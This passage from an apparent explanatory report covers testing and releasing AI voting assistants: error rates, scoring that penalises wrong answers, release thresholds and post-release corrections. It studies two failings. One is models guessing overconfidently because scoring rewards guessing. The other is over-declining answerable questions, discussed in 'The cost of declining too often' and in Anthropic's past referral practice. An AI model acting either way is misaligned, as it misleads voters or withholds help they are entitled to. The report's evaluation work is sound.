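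In the Post's test, the guides that named a district named the wrong one 22% of the time. Correct districts are public record, so a district lookup should remove nearly all of these errors if its boundaries are current, although nobody compared the same chatbots with and without one. The tester should include addresses near boundaries, in new buildings, and in areas that recently changed district.

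### A voter guide that people trusted

Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that researchers built on Ballotpedia data for the 2024 election. They tested it in an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, some of whom used the guide while others used whatever source they preferred. People who used the guide rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party's supporters, and they chose candidates who more closely matched their policy preferences.

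The accuracy rating reflects users' opinions, and they could have given the same rating to a guide with many errors, since people are poor at noticing false political claims, as the persuasion experiments found. Measuring the guide's accuracy would require comparing its answers with an answer key. The closer match between voters and candidates is more encouraging, because it would be hard to achieve with badly wrong information, but it doesn't measure how often the guide was wrong. *A nonpartisan source grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), which reports the experiment, also stresses the need for independent evaluation.

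The Stanford team plans to compare the accuracy and neutrality of leading AI models with those of VoteMate, a nonprofit's assistant that works alongside a voter's ballot and uses data from Democracy Works, Ballotpedia and other sources. The team includes VoteMate's chief executive and a Ballotpedia director, so it should let other researchers check the questions and grades.

### Linking to election officials

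Links to official election sources are easy to add, but chatbots often leave them out. States United found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's election site less than half the time. In ISD's test with leading questions, 81% of English answers and 69% of Spanish answers directed people to an official source. GPT-5.5 and Grok did so more than 90% of the time, while Meta's Muse Spark did so only about 40% of the time.

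A link to a trusted source doesn't correct errors in the answer above it. ChatGPT and Claude already link to a trusted partner's site below many election answers, but the Post still found serious errors in their guides. Jevin West, who co-founded a research center on misinformation at the University of Washington, told the Post that these links were a step in the right direction but that disclaimers have limited effect because people don't check official sources. The link should therefore come before the details and open the exact page or tool the voter needs, and an automatic check should confirm every day that it still works.

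Anthropic once relied almost entirely on links. In *Preparing for global elections in 2024*, it said it steered people away from Claude on topics where invented answers would be unacceptable, including elections. Its 2026 plan to answer from official data should help more voters, provided someone measures whether the answers are right.

### Rewarding a model for admitting doubt

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model can only gain by guessing, so developers who train for high scores also train models to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposes a different rule. The test tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability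 that the model is right, its expected score for answering is:

Expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model scores best by following the instruction. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75, and 9 points when t is 0.9. The 2025 paper prints 2 points for 0.75, which doesn't fit its own formula.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how the scoring rule affects the case for a simple safeguard. They put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models. With the safeguard, each model answered twice and checked whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined to answer if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

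| Model | Right, without and with the safeguard | Wrong, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

With the safeguard, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That is a very good tradeoff for voting questions, but a company that looked only at the percentage of right answers would reject the safeguard. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt and adapted the safeguard to it, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

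Telling a model to be careful was not enough. When the instructions set the threshold at 75% or 90%, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so declining every question would have scored better. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the models were strongly overconfident. The problem may be larger or smaller for a voting assistant, because the test used hard trivia questions and models that are no longer the newest. The safeguard also can't catch an outdated deadline if the model gives it both times.

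### The cost of declining too often

Declining also has a cost, and it depends on where the chatbot sends people. Let c be the average harm of a serious error and d the average harm of sending someone elsewhere. If the chatbot is right with probability p, answering does an expected harm of (1 − p)c. It should answer when that is less than d:

Answer if p > 1 − d/c

If the chatbot can open the state's polling-place lookup, a referral might do 2% as much harm as a serious error, and the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 98% likely to be right. If it can offer only a phone line that is usually busy, a referral might do 20% as much harm, and the threshold drops to 80%. These percentages are invented for illustration. Kalai and colleagues' 9-point penalty for a wrong answer suits cases where a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a referral.

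A model's stated confidence is unreliable, so developers have to approximate this rule. For example, an assistant could give a deadline only when it finds a current entry for that deadline in official data.

A test that counts only wrong answers will reward chatbots that rarely give definite answers, so testers should also set a limit on how often a chatbot may decline questions whose answers are in the answer key.

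An assistant can often do better than decline to answer. De la Fuente and colleagues found that models frequently gave a definite answer when the rule depended on the voter's circumstances. The assistant can instead ask for the missing fact or give the answer for each case. If it has the deadline but not the polling place, it can state the deadline and link to a polling place lookup.

### A worked release decision

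Suppose the state containing the fictional Marlow County has built an assistant that answers questions about voting procedure and refers questions about candidates and policy to other sources. Before collecting any answers, the election office adopts the limits proposed earlier for deadlines, eligibility and stable facts. It adds one limit for polling places and districts and another for unnecessary referrals.

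Staff draw 2,000 questions about deadlines and eligibility from the helpline's log, half in English and half in Spanish, and use each question once. They allow up to four serious errors, the most that would still leave them 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 0.5%. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1% would pass about 95% of the time, and one with a rate of exactly 0.5% would pass about 3% of the time. Even if all four errors were in one language, the office could be 95% confident that the rate in that language was below 1%.

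Software checks the answers about polling places and districts, and two people independently grade the rest. At three minutes per answer, grading the deadline and eligibility questions alone takes them about 200 hours.

| What staff measure | Limit | Answers | Most allowed | First test | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors on deadlines and eligibility | 0.5% | 2,000 | 4 | **17** | 2 |
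| Wrong polling places and districts | 0.5% | 2,000 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answers on stable facts | 2% | 500 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Answerable questions declined | 10% | 4,500 | 450 | 180 | 315 |

The assistant fails the first test on deadlines and eligibility. It would have looked acceptable under a single 0.5% limit for everything, because it made only 20 errors of the kinds in the first three rows across all 4,500 answers, or 0.4%.

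Eleven of the 17 serious errors occurred because the assistant took an old ballot-request deadline from a 2024 Spanish-language PDF that is still on the state's website. In the other six, the voter had recently moved, and the assistant assumed that the move was within the same county.

The office removes the PDF and has software insert every deadline from a dated table that election staff maintain, so the model no longer supplies the date. When someone mentions a move, the assistant now asks when they moved and from where, and refers them to the county clerk if they can't say.

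Staff then repeat the whole test, because a change that fixes one type of answer can damage another. They use new questions, since the developers have seen the old ones and may have fixed only the answers to those. The assistant makes two serious errors, so the office is 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. Unnecessary referrals rise from 4% to 7%, still within the limit. The office releases the assistant and publishes the questions, grades and model version.

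If the retest had failed, the office could still have released the other functions and answered every question about deadlines and eligibility with a link. It should not have kept retesting until the assistant passed, because an assistant with a true error rate of exactly 0.5% has about a one-in-four chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The office should allow another test only after a documented fix, and should publish failed tests too.

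### After release

Even at an error rate of 0.1%, a chatbot answering 200,000 questions about deadlines and eligibility would make about 200 serious errors. The rate can also rise without warning, so the office should decide in advance which events require a new test.

| Event | What staff do |
|---|---|
| New law or rule | Update the answer key before the law takes effect, then retest every question it touches |
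| Court ruling | Replace the affected answers with a link the same day, until staff have updated and retested them |
| New model version | Run the full test with new questions before switching, and keep the old version until it passes |
| Change to the data feed or district boundaries | Recheck all addresses in the affected area and a sample elsewhere |
| Confirmed serious error | Test similar questions in every language |

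Staff should also repeat a small fixed set of questions every week, in case a supplier changes the model without notice. A company with a general chatbot has to select election questions deliberately. According to The News International, Anthropic analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude and found that 0.51% were about elections or voting. At that rate, the company would have to sample about 390,000 conversations at random to get 2,000 on the subject.

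Users and officials need an easy way to report errors. A button beside each answer can save the question, the answer, its sources, the time and the model version, so that a person can check the report against the official rule. In the last weeks before an election, this check should take hours rather than days. De la Fuente and colleagues ask AI companies to give election officials and researchers clearer ways to report errors, since many of the errors ISD found came from specific sources that someone could correct. Amazon paused Alexa's voter guides, which shows that a company can act quickly once it knows about a problem. But most users won't recognise a wrong deadline, so a lack of reports is not evidence that the answers are right.

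Correcting the assistant doesn't help people who already have the wrong answer. To reach them, the election office has to record which entry in its data each answer used. Suppose staff discover on October 12 that the assistant has been giving October 29 as the ballot-request deadline instead of October 23. They search the log and find 1,400 such answers. The office texts the correct date that day to the 900 recipients who had agreed to get text messages. For the others, it puts a notice at the top of the assistant and on its website and asks local news outlets to report the correction. If staff find the error only after October 23, the message should explain how people can still vote, for example in person. The log could reveal who asked about what, so the office should store phone numbers separately and delete them after the election.
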